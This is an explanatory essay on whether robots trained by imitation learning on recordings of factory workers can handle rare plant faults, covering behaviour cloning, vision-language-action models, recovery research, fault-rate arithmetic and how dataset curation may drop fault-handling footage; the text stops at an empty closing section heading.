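# Do Robots Trained on Worker Demonstrations Learn to Handle Rare Industrial Failures?

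## How robots are trained on workers' demonstrations

In learning from demonstration, also called imitation learning, a person performs a task while sensors record it, and an algorithm uses the recording to train a program that makes a robot produce similar motions in similar circumstances. Traditionally, an engineer programs a factory robot's path point by point, and the arm repeats it. This works well for welding the same seam on the same car body all day, but much less well for jobs in which parts arrive in a heap or cloth bunches up. Companies now hope to automate such jobs by recording people doing them.

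The resulting program, called a policy, maps what the robot senses at a given moment to what it does next. Each recording of a person doing the task is called a demonstration. At one station in a metal shop, for example, a worker might take a flat steel blank from a stack, set it in a press against two locating pins, step clear, start the press and lift out the formed part. The cycle takes perhaps fifteen seconds, and the worker repeats it well over a thousand times in a shift.

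### What the recordings contain

In teleoperation, a person drives the robot itself. The controls may be a virtual-reality headset, a pair of hand controllers, or a small replica arm whose joints the real arm follows. At the press, the operator would steer a robot arm through the loading cycle while a computer recorded the robot's camera images, its joint positions and the operator's commands many times a second. The commands make these recordings especially useful because they are already in the form that the policy will have to produce. The recordings are also expensive, which *Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) attributes to the cost of setting up the hardware and the need for expert operators. The paper adds that relying on a real robot limits where anyone can record.

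Their solution was a hand-held gripper with a two-fingered jaw like the robot's. The person does the job with this device, squeezing a trigger to close the jaw. It weighs 780 grams, and its only sensor is a sports camera with a very wide lens. Software uses the video and the camera's built-in motion sensor to reconstruct the gripper's position and orientation at each instant, and markers on the fingers show how wide the jaw is open. The robot later carries the same camera in the same place above the same fingers, so its images look almost identical to those in the recordings. Software discards motions outside the robot arm's reach, leaving images paired with gripper motions that the arm can carry out. Working this way is somewhat unnatural, since our press worker would have to load blanks with a trigger-operated jaw instead of ten fingers.

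Egocentric video, recorded by a head-mounted camera, disturbs the work least. It shows the hands, the parts and the workplace, but not robot actions such as joint positions or gripper commands. Developers have to estimate hand motion from the images, and ordinary video doesn't directly measure how hard the fingers pressed. *一小時10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026), a report for the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes a sewing worker who can feel whether the cloth lies straight and adjusts her grip accordingly. The camera on her head captures the adjustment but little of the touch that prompted it.

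According to the same report, an hour of teleoperation on a real robot sells for about 500 to 1,000 yuan, and an hour recorded with portable equipment and no robot sells for about 100 to 300 yuan. The sewing worker's factory paid her an extra 10 yuan an hour.

### Behaviour cloning

The simplest way to turn such recordings into a policy is behaviour cloning, which treats copying as a prediction problem. Given what the demonstrator's sensors recorded at a certain moment, predict what the demonstrator did next. Write o for the observation, a for the action recorded with it, and D for the whole collection of such pairs. The policy π assigns a probability π(a|o) to each action it might take on seeing o, and training adjusts the policy's internal numbers, θ, so as to maximise

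$$\sum_{(o,a)\in D} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o).$$

*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a work on verifiable robots, writes the same objective as a loss to minimise, with a minus sign and an average in place of the sum. The logarithm penalises bad predictions heavily. A recorded action lowers the original sum by about 0.1 if the policy gave it a probability of 0.9, but by about 4.6 if the policy gave it 0.01.

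Suppose the press recordings contain 1,000 moments when a blank sits slightly off its pins. In 950 of them the worker nudges it square, and in the other 50 she starts the press anyway. If the images look alike, the policy must give nudging the same probability p in every case. These moments then contribute 950 log p + 50 log(1 − p) to the sum, which is largest at p = 0.95. If the trained policy samples its actions from these probabilities, it will nudge the blank 95% of the time and start the press the other 5%.

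Perhaps the 50 cases were lapses, or perhaps she could feel that those blanks were close enough. The training is the same either way, since no term in the sum depends on her reasons or on whether the part came out good. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) states more generally that maximising this sum amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the human's choices and the robot's over the recorded situations. A textbook, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), gives two assumptions needed for this to be a sensible goal: the expert acts optimally, and the right action in any situation can be inferred from the demonstrations.

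A cloned policy can adjust to changes in the scene instead of just replaying the recording. It typically predicts a short run of actions, executes the first part, takes new images and predicts again, so if the stack of blanks has shifted a few centimetres, the arm can move to its new position. But this responsiveness has limits, as *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* notes. The inputs must distinguish between situations that call for different actions, and an early mistake can carry the robot into states the demonstrator rarely visited, where further mistakes are more likely. A situation that appears nowhere in D contributes no term to the sum, so the policy's behaviour there is generalised from other cases.

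### Vision-language-action models and human video

A policy trained only on the press recordings would be of little use at any other machine, so most current work starts from a model trained on much broader data. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, begins as a vision-language model, a large neural network trained on images and text. Developers then train it further on robot data until it outputs motions. It takes in camera images and an instruction such as "load the next blank", and returns the next stretch of movement. The training on robot data is still largely behaviour cloning, with the instruction added to the observation. Physical Intelligence, an American company, released its first VLA in October 2024. Since October 2026, it has let outside developers upload their own data and fine-tune its latest models for their robots.

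Human video is harder to use because the action half of each pair is missing. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the missing actions. Their data collectors wore a head camera and, in some trials, two wrist cameras. Software tracked the head's movement and the 3D positions of 17 points on each hand. The researchers used points on the palm and two fingers to define a stand-in for the robot's gripper, and recorded its movement as though it were a robot action. They did not estimate how far the hand was open, so the policy learned gripper commands from robot data alone. They then fine-tuned a VLA on equal parts human video of a new situation and robot data from the most similar existing task.

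Adding the human videos raised success at tidying a spice rack from 32% to 71% in a kitchen that appeared only in those videos. In another test, the robot data covered putting eggs into cartons, but only the human videos showed sorting them by colour. Without the videos, the robot placed eggs more or less at random and got 57% right. Adding them raised this to 78%. These gains depended on the model's earlier training. Models previously trained on no robot data, or on only a quarter of the available variety, gained nothing from the human videos.

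The egg test is the encouraging one for anyone hoping that robots will learn unusual skills from watching workers, because the sorting rule was not in the robot data. However, it was in the human data because the team had chosen in advance to teach sorting. Collectors then recorded five hours of it, repeating the task with their hands kept in view.

Other groups have used a much higher proportion of human video. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), a survey, describes the field as moving towards policies that learn mainly from people, with robot data as "a thin alignment layer". For example, according to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), the developers of a project named EgoScale used 20,854 hours of egocentric video, then about 50 hours of human recordings made with gloves and with cameras positioned as they are on the robot, and only about 4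 hours of data from the robot. Task completion rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000. The robot's hand had joints similar to those of a human hand, which presumably helped.

The largest recent example, NVIDIA's GR00T 2, combines all three kinds of recording. NVIDIA announced the model on 9 November 2026, and 易 (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, reports that it was trained on about 403,000 hours of egocentric video, 10,000 hours from hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. More than 90% of those hours are therefore egocentric video, which contains no robot actions. GR00T 2 is what NVIDIA calls a world action model, which predicts future camera images as well as actions, whereas a VLA predicts only actions. Ordinary video can help train the image prediction even without recorded commands. In NVIDIA's own announcement, *Practice Makes Precise*, Docca (2026)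 says that Foxconn is applying the model to server manufacturing and that Siemens is evaluating it for several industrial uses.

### Who the demonstrators are

Behaviour cloning treats the demonstrator as an expert, so the demonstrator's skill matters. Some demonstrators are experienced workers recorded at their own stations. AFP reporters, in an account published in Dawn, saw eight people wearing head cameras and smart glasses at a factory in Karur, a textile town in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, where workers were attaching labels to caps and ironing cloth bags. Objectways, a company that supplies data to AI developers, provided the equipment. In China's Guangdong province, two data suppliers told Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, that they were working with dozens of electronics and packaging factories, whose workers wear head cameras and wrist sensors.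 Some factory owners there have been reluctant because they fear that recording would slow the line.

Workers do not always know why they are being recorded. openDemocracy interviewed 20 workers from two garment factories in Delhi's industrial belt for an investigation published in The Wire as *Told to train AI models, Indian workers fought back*. Managers had asked them to wear head cameras made by a startup, Egolab, without telling them why. The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026) reports that human resources staff at one factory outside Delhi told tailors the footage would show clients the quality of their work and bring in orders, which would lead to pay rises. A few of the tailors suspected otherwise, pried the cameras open and watched the footage on their phones. Keeping the purpose from workers raises questions about consent and can also affect the quality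 of the demonstrations, because a tailor who believes the footage is meant to impress customers has no reason to explain an odd decision aloud and some reason to hide a problem.

Many other demonstrators have never held the job they are demonstrating. Objectways also has an office in Karur with a model bathroom, where AFP photographed a worker folding towels with a camera on his head. China has more than 40 state-backed robot training centres, some with mock car assembly lines, according to eWeek's *China Opens ‘Robot Schools’ to Prepare Humanoids for Work, Home Tasks*, which quotes a project leader as saying that trainers may repeat one action hundreds or even tens of thousands of times. At one such centre, a robotics startup employs hundreds of young people who spend their days in virtual-reality headsets and exoskeletons, according to SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human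 ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026). These full-time demonstrators may become very good at steering a robot arm to a press without ever having operated a press themselves.

Some people are now hired specifically to record demonstrations with hand-held grippers. Chinese firms advertise for "Universal Manipulation Interface data collectors" at around 20 yuan an hour and send them into factories, supermarkets and homes to tighten screws or fold clothes, according to The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human-collected training data*. The retailer JD.com wants 10 million hours of recordings within two years and plans to enlist 100,000 of its employees and 500,000 people from outside, Rest of World reports. Some of those recordings will come from warehouse staff who know their work thoroughly, but many will come from people filming their housework.

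There are reasons to expect policies trained on all this data to do more than they were shown. According to Docca's figures, GR00T 2 completed 40 of 50 test tasks at least once without any demonstration of the task, and its average success rate reached 95% with five demonstrations per task. But when Rest of World asked Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, whether teleoperation and egocentric video could produce robots that work in arbitrary surroundings, he said the idea was not crazy, "just very unproven".

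In factories, a narrower version of that doubt is whether a robot that has learned to copy routine work also learns to handle rare faults. A camera on a worker's head will mostly record the worker loading good blanks into a working press, because that fills most of a shift. But the factory also depends on that worker when a scrap of metal lodges under the tool, the pins wear, or a delivery of steel is harder than usual and every tenth part cracks.

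## What handling a rare failure involves

Metal under the press tool, worn pins and hard steel are plant faults, which start in the machine, the material or the process and would cause trouble whoever was loading the press. Execution errors are the robot's own mistakes, such as missing a grasp and dropping a blank. Most research on "failure recovery" in robots concerns execution errors, and some recent results are so good that the whole problem can seem nearly solved.

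### Execution errors and plant faults

Recovery means returning a task from a failed state to one from which the robot can complete it. In *Recova*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give the example of a pencil caught across the rim of a box, which the robot must move before the lid will close. Their system has one policy for the task and another for recovery, and a language-model program develops training examples for both in a simulated copy of the workstation. On the real robots, a vision-language model detects problems, starts a recovery, and checks the result against images from the beginning of the attempt. If no recovery works, a person demonstrates one, and the system adds it to the training data. The average success rate on four real tasks rose from 23.8% to 77.5% with data collected this way, and to 87.5% once the robots could also use their recovery skills. On one task, the rate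 of human intervention fell from 87.5% in the first round of data collection to zero in the fourth.

These are large gains, but the check on the result would miss many plant faults. For example, if the pins were already worn when the attempt began, the first images would also show worn pins.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RECOVER*, a simulated test of recovery, exclude plant faults by definition. Write G(s) = 1 when the task's goal is met in state s, and 0 otherwise. A state s_f counts as a failure only if

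$$s_t \xrightarrow{a_t} s_f, \qquad G(s_f)=0, \qquad \exists\,\pi_{\text{rec}}:\; s_f \xrightarrow{\pi_{\text{rec}}} s_T,\; G(s_T)=1.$$

This definition requires that the robot's own action a_t led to the state, the goal is unmet, carrying on as before would not be enough, and some recovery policy could still reach the original goal. The press faults don't fit, because the robot's action didn't cause them and the robot may have no way to finish. With a bad delivery of steel, the robot shouldn't finish, because it would be making cracked parts. Even on failures that fit the definition, the six models tested did poorly in the harder cases. Their best success rate on any group of tasks was 57% when they only had to retry an action, but 12% when they had to clear an obstruction they had created elsewhere in the scene.

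Research on a factory floor has also focused on the robot's own errors. At a Siemens plant in Erlangen, Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*, trained a VLA to pick transparent accessory bags from a pile and tuck them into cardboard packages. Of their 2,535 recorded episodes, 242 showed recoveries. In the common failures they report, the robot left the bag's contents on top of the product, picked up several bags, inserted a bag only partly or grasped it badly. These failures don't include torn bags or crushed boxes, which is unsurprising after about two weeks on site. General lists of failures also concentrate on robot errors. *I-FailSense* (2025) describes one with seven categories, of which six are control errors and the seventh is handling the wrong object.

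Success with execution errors therefore does not show that a robot can handle plant faults. Running a policy for another day produces more execution errors to train on, but plant faults occur only when something in the plant goes wrong. It is also fairly clear what the robot should restore after dropping a blank, whereas a plant fault can leave the scene looking normal while its cause persists.

Faults in the robot's own hardware are a borderline case. A weak gripper looks like clumsiness, but it belongs with the plant faults because the problem starts in a machine, whatever the policy commands. Arslan and Erkent (2026), in *Health-Conditioned Vision-Language-Action Models for Malfunction-Aware Robot Control*, point out that work on recovery usually ignores such wear. Hardware faults can also affect performance after they end. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models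 under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026), researchers temporarily locked a robot's joint. The longer the lock lasted, the less often the policy completed the task after the joint was released.

### Known faults and new ones

Plant faults also differ in how well the people on site know them. *Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992), a paper on displays for industrial operators, sorts events into familiar ones, unfamiliar ones that the plant's designers anticipated, and ones that nobody anticipated. A feeder that jams every week is familiar. A press frame might crack only once in ten years, but the manual may cover it. When nobody has anticipated an event, the operators have to improvise. Vicente and Rasmussen argue that engineers cannot eliminate such events through design, because they work from a list of representative scenarios that is never complete.

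This difference matters for training because engineers can stage a known but infrequent fault and record what a good operator does, but they can't stage a type of fault that nobody has thought of. Some new faults are combinations of old ones. For example, slightly worn pins and slightly hard steel might together crack parts when neither would alone, and an operator who knows both problems well could still be puzzled. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models interpret sensor data from industrial robots, uses 27 types of fault, each separate and sudden, but acknowledges that faults in production are typically compound and gradual.

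### Five abilities

Suppose the scrap of metal under the tool starts denting every part. The worker has to notice the dent and make the press safe, at least by not starting another cycle. A damaged tool could leave the same mark, so she has to diagnose the cause before correcting it. At any point she may have to decide, under uncertainty, whether to continue, adjust, repair, stop or call someone, such as a maintenance fitter. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) divide a robot's response to trouble in much the same way.

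A system can have one of these abilities without another. In *FactoryBench*, simple classifiers applied to one language model's internal activations detected faults fairly well, even when the model's own answers were worse than chance. But they identified the type of fault no better than classifiers applied to an untrained network.

Even noticing a fault can be hard. Vicente and Rasmussen describe a fault as a broken constraint, where a constraint is a relationship that holds while the system works properly. For example, forming a blank of a certain thickness should take a certain force. An operator needs to know both the thickness and the force to detect that this relationship has broken, and a camera pointed at the press doesn't measure force.

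Visible failures can also be easy to miss when the motion looks normal. *Guardian* (2025), a failure detector built on a vision-language model, caught 96% of failures where the robot made no progress, but only 61% of those where it completed the action and left the object in the wrong state or place. Many plant faults are likely to resemble the second kind, since the press completes its cycle but the part comes out wrong.

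### Which levels copying could reach

Jens Rasmussen's *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) distinguishes three levels of operator behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is smooth, practised movement that needs no conscious attention, such as seating a blank against its pins. The operator usually can't explain how she does it. In rule-based behaviour, she recognises a situation and applies a stored rule, such as "if the blank sits off its pins, nudge it square". When no rule fits, she turns to knowledge-based behaviour, using a mental model of the machine to predict what each action would do.

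His example is a flowmeter on a pipe with a valve. An operator holding the needle at a set point tracks it by skill. If the valve is shut and the meter still shows flow, the operator follows a rule and recalibrates the meter. If it shows flow even after recalibration, no rules are left to follow, and the operator has to think about how the pipework functions and what could be wrong, such as a leak.

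Behaviour cloning suits the first two levels because a policy, like a rule, maps observations to actions. A policy should therefore be able to learn to clear a familiar jam or stop at a familiar alarm, provided that the recordings contain the situation often enough and the sensors capture what distinguishes it. With the leak, however, a recording would show the operator going to a particular joint in the pipe and tightening it, but not the mental model that led there, which the operator will need again for the next unfamiliar fault. Rasmussen wrote that the cues that trigger rules cannot be used to "predict the response of an environment to unfamiliar disturbances". Copying alone therefore seems unlikely to teach a policy to diagnose new faults, unless the policy has learned a working model of the machine elsewhere.

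People struggle at this level too. Rasmussen quotes testimony to Congress from operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. They had looked for a procedure that fit what was happening, but as one of them said, "It has not been written, in fact." A fair standard for a robot is how well experienced operators actually handle such failures, including the mistakes they make.

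Experts may also reason from scratch less often than one would expect. Vicente and Rasmussen describe studies by the psychologist Gary Klein of more than a hundred non-routine cases in firefighting, military operations and engineering design. The experts often recognised a workable response straight away instead of analysing their options. If factory operators handle most odd faults this way, robots could copy more of their competence than the leak example suggests. But those experts drew on long and varied experience, and a training set would need to be comparably extensive and varied.

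### Three hard cases

A robot may drop a part because its grip was too weak, or because the part is oily or heavier than usual. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, simulated 2,200 failed lifts caused by too weak a grip, too heavy an object or too little friction. A classifier using force and gripper measurements identified the cause correctly 99% of the time, while none using camera images got above 55%. Guessing would get about a third right. The gap is partly due to the simulator, whose images don't show weight or friction. A real camera might pick up the sheen of oil.

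Each cause in their simulation has its own repair, and they work out when the robot should ask a person first. The right repair costs 1 unit, trying a wrong one adds 10, and a question costs 3. The person answers correctly 80% of the time, unhelpfully 15% and wrongly 5%. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability p, the expected costs are

$$\text{act: } p + 11(1-p) = 11 - 10p,$$
$$\text{ask: } 3 + 0.8 + 0.15\,(11-10p) + 0.05 \times 11 = 6 - 1.5p.$$

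Asking is better than acting when p, the probability that the robot's diagnosis is correct, is below about 0.59. A robot that diagnoses from images with 55% accuracy should ask, and one that uses force data with 99% accuracy should act.

To have learned this case, the robot must respond differently to different causes. It can pick the part up again after a poor grip, but after the fourth slip in an hour it should tell someone that the blanks are arriving oily. A tester could change the cause while keeping the scene's appearance the same, and see whether the response changes. Counting how often the robot declines to diagnose would not be enough, because that rate can depend on the order of the answer options. In three of Pathak and Krishna's comparisons, vision-language models answered "cannot be determined" in at least 78% of cases when that option was last in the list, but in 6% or less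 when it was first.

Suppose a feeder, a machine that delivers small parts one at a time, has stopped with a part stuck in its track. Either the part is bent, or the track has worn and good parts are tipping over in it. The two stoppages look alike on camera. Removing the part fixes the first problem, but if the track is worn, the feeder will soon stop again. An operator might examine the part, recall that this is the third stoppage since lunch, and weigh how likely each cause is. A robot that always removes the part will pass any test that ends when the feeder restarts. To show that it has learned to handle the case, it must look for evidence that distinguishes the causes and change its response when the stoppage recurs. Recognizing a repeat stoppage takes memory, which many policies lack. Zhu and colleagues had to drop a bag-shaking step from their packing task, partly because their VLA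 had no memory and could not easily reproduce repetitive motions.

Finally, an operator may stop a machine that runs normally but sounds wrong. Every part so far is good, so nothing has failed by the LIBERO-Recover definition. Silent video shows no reason for the stop, so a policy cloned from it may ignore such stops or reproduce them at random, like the policy that started the press on 5% of misplaced blanks. A robot has learned the case if it stops when the sound is present and carries on when it isn't, with few enough false alarms for the factory to tolerate. Ideally, it would also react to worrying noises that differ from the recorded ones. A correct stop is hard to verify because it prevents the breakdown that would have confirmed it. Someone has to open the machine and check, and sometimes they will find that the operator was wrong.

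This last case may need less reasoning than the feeder case. An experienced operator probably recognises the sound much as people recognise a voice, so a microphone might help the robot more than a better model of the machine. Kim and colleagues cite work in which combining audio with camera and depth data helped identify ambiguous failures.

### The sceptical argument and the case against it

The sceptical argument about robots trained on worker demonstrations has five premises:

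1. Rare faults are scarce in the recordings.
2. The recordings omit much of the operator's judgment, such as what she heard, felt, remembered, or considered and rejected.
3. Copied behaviour does not extend to faults that are absent from the recordings.
4. Additional data, whether from people taking over running robots, from staged failures or from interviews with operators, does not fully close the gap.
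5. Ordinary tests do not reveal the gap.

If all five premises are true, a company could install a robot that does routine work very well and not discover its limits until a rare fault occurs. The argument depends most on the third premise, since a policy that could work out unrecorded faults on its own would not need many examples of them. The fifth makes the gap dangerous, because a company that knew its robot's limits could keep an experienced operator nearby.

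One opposing argument is that datasets are growing, so a fault that is rare in one worker's recordings may appear many times in several hundred thousand hours of video from many factories. In *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) find strong growth in every type of robot training data they survey, but also that most datasets heavily favour successful demonstrations and that developers frequently discard failed ones. The shortage of failed demonstrations supports the first premise for now, but developers could start keeping them.

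Robots can also pool their experience. Liu and colleagues ran Recova on four workstations at once, so a demonstration at one could improve the policies used at all four. A fault that occurs once in five years on any one press would occur about four times a week across a fleet of 1,000. After the first few cases, the other robots could use a policy trained on that fault. Pooling works best for faults that many sites share, and less well for those caused by local conditions such as a damp building or a local supplier's steel.

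Broad pretraining addresses the second and third premises more directly. A model trained on maintenance manuals may have learned about faults that no camera has recorded, and perhaps about the reasons behind an operator's response. In *FactoryBench*, however, the best of six language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, scored only 21.5% on questions that asked for a diagnosis and a remedy. It scored zero on several faults that cause no sudden change in force or speed, such as a missing screw. The researchers suspect that it led the others because it was trained on more industrial documentation, which would suggest that training on manuals helps. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores may understate what pretraining can do.

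The last reply is that a robot doesn't need to solve every fault if it can stop safely and call someone. Kim and colleagues regard handing control to a person as the most reliable response once a robot can no longer justify continuing alone. The factory would still depend on experienced operators, but one of them might look after many machines. The robot would not diagnose or correct new faults, but it would still have to notice that something is wrong, and a robot with only cameras would not notice the machine that sounds wrong.

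## How many rare faults the recordings contain

Counting can largely settle whether rare faults are scarce in the recordings, as the first premise claims. The number of examples of a fault depends on how long people recorded, how much of that time they spent at machines that can have the fault, and how often it happens there. Developers then edit the footage, and some edits may remove the minutes in which a worker deals with a fault.

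### Expected examples of a single fault

Let H be the hours recorded, s the share of those hours spent at a given type of station, and r the number of times the fault occurs per hour of work there. The expected number of examples is

$$\lambda = H \times s \times r.$$

If the fault strikes at random and at a steady rate, the chance that the collection contains at least one example is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - e^{-\lambda}.$$

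Suppose a press fault occurs once in 2,000 hours, which is about once a year on a press that runs a single shift, and press loading makes up 1% of the recordings. A collection of 10,000 hours then has 100 hours of press loading, so the expected number of examples of the fault is 0.05 and the chance of at least one is about 5%. With 100,000 hours, the expected number is 0.5 and the chance is about 39%. With a million hours, the expected number is 5 and the chance is about 99%.

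These rates are only illustrative. The table gives the expected count for some others, with the station type still filling 1% of the hours.

| How often the fault occurs | 10,000 hours | 100,000 hours | 1,000,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 8 hours | 12.5 | 125 | 1,250 |
| Once in 200 hours | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Once in 2,000 hours | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Once in 20,000 hours | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

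A jam that happens once a shift should therefore appear several times even in a small collection. A press frame crack that happens once in ten years of single-shift operation would probably be missing from a million hours of recordings.

One example may also be too few to learn from, and it isn't clear how many a policy needs. If it needs ten, the chance of recording at least that many is only about 3% when the expected count is 5. GR00T 2 did well with five demonstrations per task, so five good examples might teach a policy a lot. But people recorded those demonstrations to teach the task, whereas five faults in a million hours of video would probably be unlabeled. If each lasted ten minutes, they would fill less than a millionth of the footage and barely affect the training, unless someone found them and gave them extra weight.

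### The share of faults that nobody has recorded

The expected count only works for a fault that someone has already thought of. To estimate how often a robot will meet a type of fault that is absent from the data, statisticians use the Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Count the events in a log, n, and the number of types that occurred exactly once, f₁. The unseen share, meaning the probability that the next event is of a new type, is then roughly

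$$\text{unseen share} \approx \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

For example, if a factory has logged 400 stoppages and 36 types of stoppage occurred only once, there is about a 9% chance that the next stoppage will be of a type not yet logged.

It may seem odd that faults in the log can reveal anything about faults outside it. Suppose type i has an expected count of λᵢ over the logged period, and all these counts add up to n. The chance that type i is missing from the log is e^(−λᵢ), and the chance that the next event is of type i is λᵢ/n. Multiplying these and adding up over all types gives

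$$\text{expected unseen share} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{n}\, e^{-\lambda_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i}.$$

λᵢe^(−λᵢ) is also the chance that type i occurs exactly once, so the last sum is the expected value of f₁. We can therefore use f₁ to estimate the sum without knowing the individual rates or even how many types exist.

The derivation assumes that stoppages are independent, but real ones often come in bursts. If a worn track stops a feeder six times in an afternoon, the log gains six events from one cause, which tends to make the estimate too low. The derivation also assumes that the future resembles the logged period, which fails when the factory changes its product or its steel supplier. Finally, the estimate depends on how stoppages are sorted into types. An error code meaning "part stuck in track" covers both the bent part and the worn track from the feeder example,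 so sorting by code can count a new fault as a type already seen.

The estimate also doesn't measure how hard the new faults will be. An experienced operator may clear some of them in seconds.

### Stoppages in real factories

*Temporal data mining for root-cause analysis of machine faults* (Laxman, Shadid and colleagues, 2009) describes a system for analysing the fault logs of a General Motors engine plant and reproduces 26 entries from one day in 2004. If each combination of station and error code counts as a type, the entries contain 14 types, 8 of which appear once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next entry is a new type is 8/26, or 31%. This is very rough, and a longer log would probably give a lower figure because some of the types that appear once would recur.

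Even in this short log, some errors repeat within minutes. One station reported the same error at 6:01 and again at 6:04. If repeats within 15 minutes count as a single stoppage, the log has 23 events and 9 types that occur only once, which raises the estimate to 39%.

Twenty-two of the 26 faults lasted two minutes or less. The other four lasted 3, 6, 7 and 13 minutes, and each was of a type that appeared only once. One-off types made up less than a third of the entries but 33 of the 54 minutes of fault time. This is what we would expect if people fix familiar faults quickly and need longer for unfamiliar ones. However, the data cover one day at one plant, and the control system cleared some faults without human help, so it would be rash to generalise.

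Watching one machine for much longer may still yield few examples. *Predicting machine failures from multivariate time series* (Pinciroli Vago, Forbicini and Fraternali, 2024) used a year of sensor data from a machine that wraps loaded pallets in plastic film. Among the alert codes that the manufacturer considered most relevant, all but two occurred fewer than ten times. The researchers ended up studying a single code, for the device that controls a motor's speed, and had 13 alarms to work with. Even those developed differently, with film tension falling slowly before some and the turntable suddenly speeding up before another.

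The most frequent code that year recorded presses of the emergency button, and Pinciroli Vago and colleagues had to discard it. The plant manager confirmed that operators often pressed the button as a quick way to turn the machine off. A policy cloned from these operators would learn from many emergency stops made when there was no emergency.

A larger public log, the *Packaging Industry Anomaly DEtection (PIADE) Dataset* (2022), covers five packaging machines for 15 to 24 months each and contains 133 types of alert. Its 429,394 rows are intervals of production, idleness or downtime, so the total is not a count of stoppages. Each row also includes any alarm code that was active, and researchers could use these codes to estimate the unseen share better than 26 entries allow.

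### The large video collections

Two of the most relevant collections of factory video come from the data supplier Build AI. *Egocentric-10K* contains 10,000 hours, all recorded in factories, and *Egocentric-100K* contains 100,405 hours of manual labour. Both consist of silent clips with a median length of three minutes. Each worker's clips are numbered in order, so a developer could join them to follow a longer problem. The average worker contributed 4.68 hours (about half a shift) to the smaller collection and 7.06 hours (about a full shift) to the larger.

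A worker recorded for seven hours has about a 0.35% chance of meeting a given once-a-year fault. If every station were prone to one such fault, Egocentric-100K would contain about 50 incidents in total, or about 500 if every station were prone to ten. Rare faults may be fairly numerous overall, but they would be spread over every kind of station in the 85 factories that Build AI lists, with few or no examples of any particular fault. The dataset's description doesn't break down the hours by type of machine or count the stoppages, so checking this would require going through the video.

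The third collection is much better documented. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the first 10,124 hours of a dataset that is planned to reach 100,000. More than 12,000 people wore a phone on their head to record themselves doing their own work in their workplaces and homes. The work ranges from bricklaying to pet grooming, and manufacturing and assembly make up 5.4% of the hours. A single station type would have to take up almost a fifth of the manufacturing footage to fill 1% of the dataset, so the 1% in the earlier calculation was generous.

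The manufacturing recordings include 321 hours from 307 people labelled as factory and production line work. This label is broad enough to include a watchmaker assembling a movement at a bench. Even if all 321 hours showed press loading, the expected number of faults that occur once every 2,000 hours would be 0.16, and the chance of recording at least one would be about 15%.

Amirian and colleagues cite research with hand-held grippers in which the benefit of more demonstrations levelled off at around 50 for each pairing of environment and object, while new environments and objects continued to help. Developers who act on this finding will record briefly in many places. Their policies should cope better with an unfamiliar workshop, but the developers will have few hours of recordings from any one machine.

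### How curation could delete fault handling

The HubEgo video goes through nine stages between the phone and the public release. Several of them select for uninterrupted manual work:

- A vision-language model divides each recording into segments and keeps only those in which the worker's hands perform the named task.
- Two more models examine one frame per second for hands. The pipeline drops recordings in which the hands are mostly out of view, and cuts every long stretch without hands from the rest.
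- Further models look for children, other people's faces and private text, which includes documents and screens. When they flag a face or text in two or more frames in a row, the pipeline cuts those frames and five seconds on either side. If they flag only one, it withholds the whole segment.

These are reasonable choices for a dataset meant to teach hand skills while protecting people's privacy. As a result, at least one hand appears in an estimated 94.7% of sampled frames, and workers are on task 96.9% of the time.

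When the feeder jams, the worker stops and looks into the track with her hands at her sides. She reads the alarm on the control panel, checks the manual, asks a colleague, and then clears the track by hand. The pipeline might keep only the clearing, because the earlier footage may include a long stretch without hands and shows a screen, a document, and a face. It might drop the clearing too if the model classifies it as outside the named task. The remaining footage would show normal feeding, perhaps a few seconds of pulling at a stuck part, and then more normal feeding. The cues she used to choose her response would be gone, along with those a camera never records.

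This is an inference, because Amirian and colleagues do not count faults before or after curation and have not released the footage they cut. The task names are also broad, so a model might well classify clearing a jam as part of "factory and production line work". A good deal of troubleshooting remains where it is the named task. For example, the collection has 323 hours at phone and electronics repair benches, and 818 hours in which the main activity is repair or maintenance. Those hours could help a policy learn to take apart broken objects, but they are less likely to show a production worker deciding whether to stop a line.

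Hub Labs, the company that made the dataset, could test this inference by having reviewers watch a sample of the removed minutes and count how many contain a stoppage. The catalogue records where each episode begins and ends in the original recording, so anyone can find the removed minutes.

Payment rules may have a similar effect before footage reaches a pipeline. 易 reports that a Chinese data company, 觅蜂科技, pays collectors a base rate of 20 yuan per valid hour and rejects invalid video. 易 also reports that collectors pay 19 to 39 yuan a day to rent the equipment. If half an hour spent waiting for a fitter counts as invalid, a collector has good reason to switch the camera off during the wait.

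### Success-only filtering

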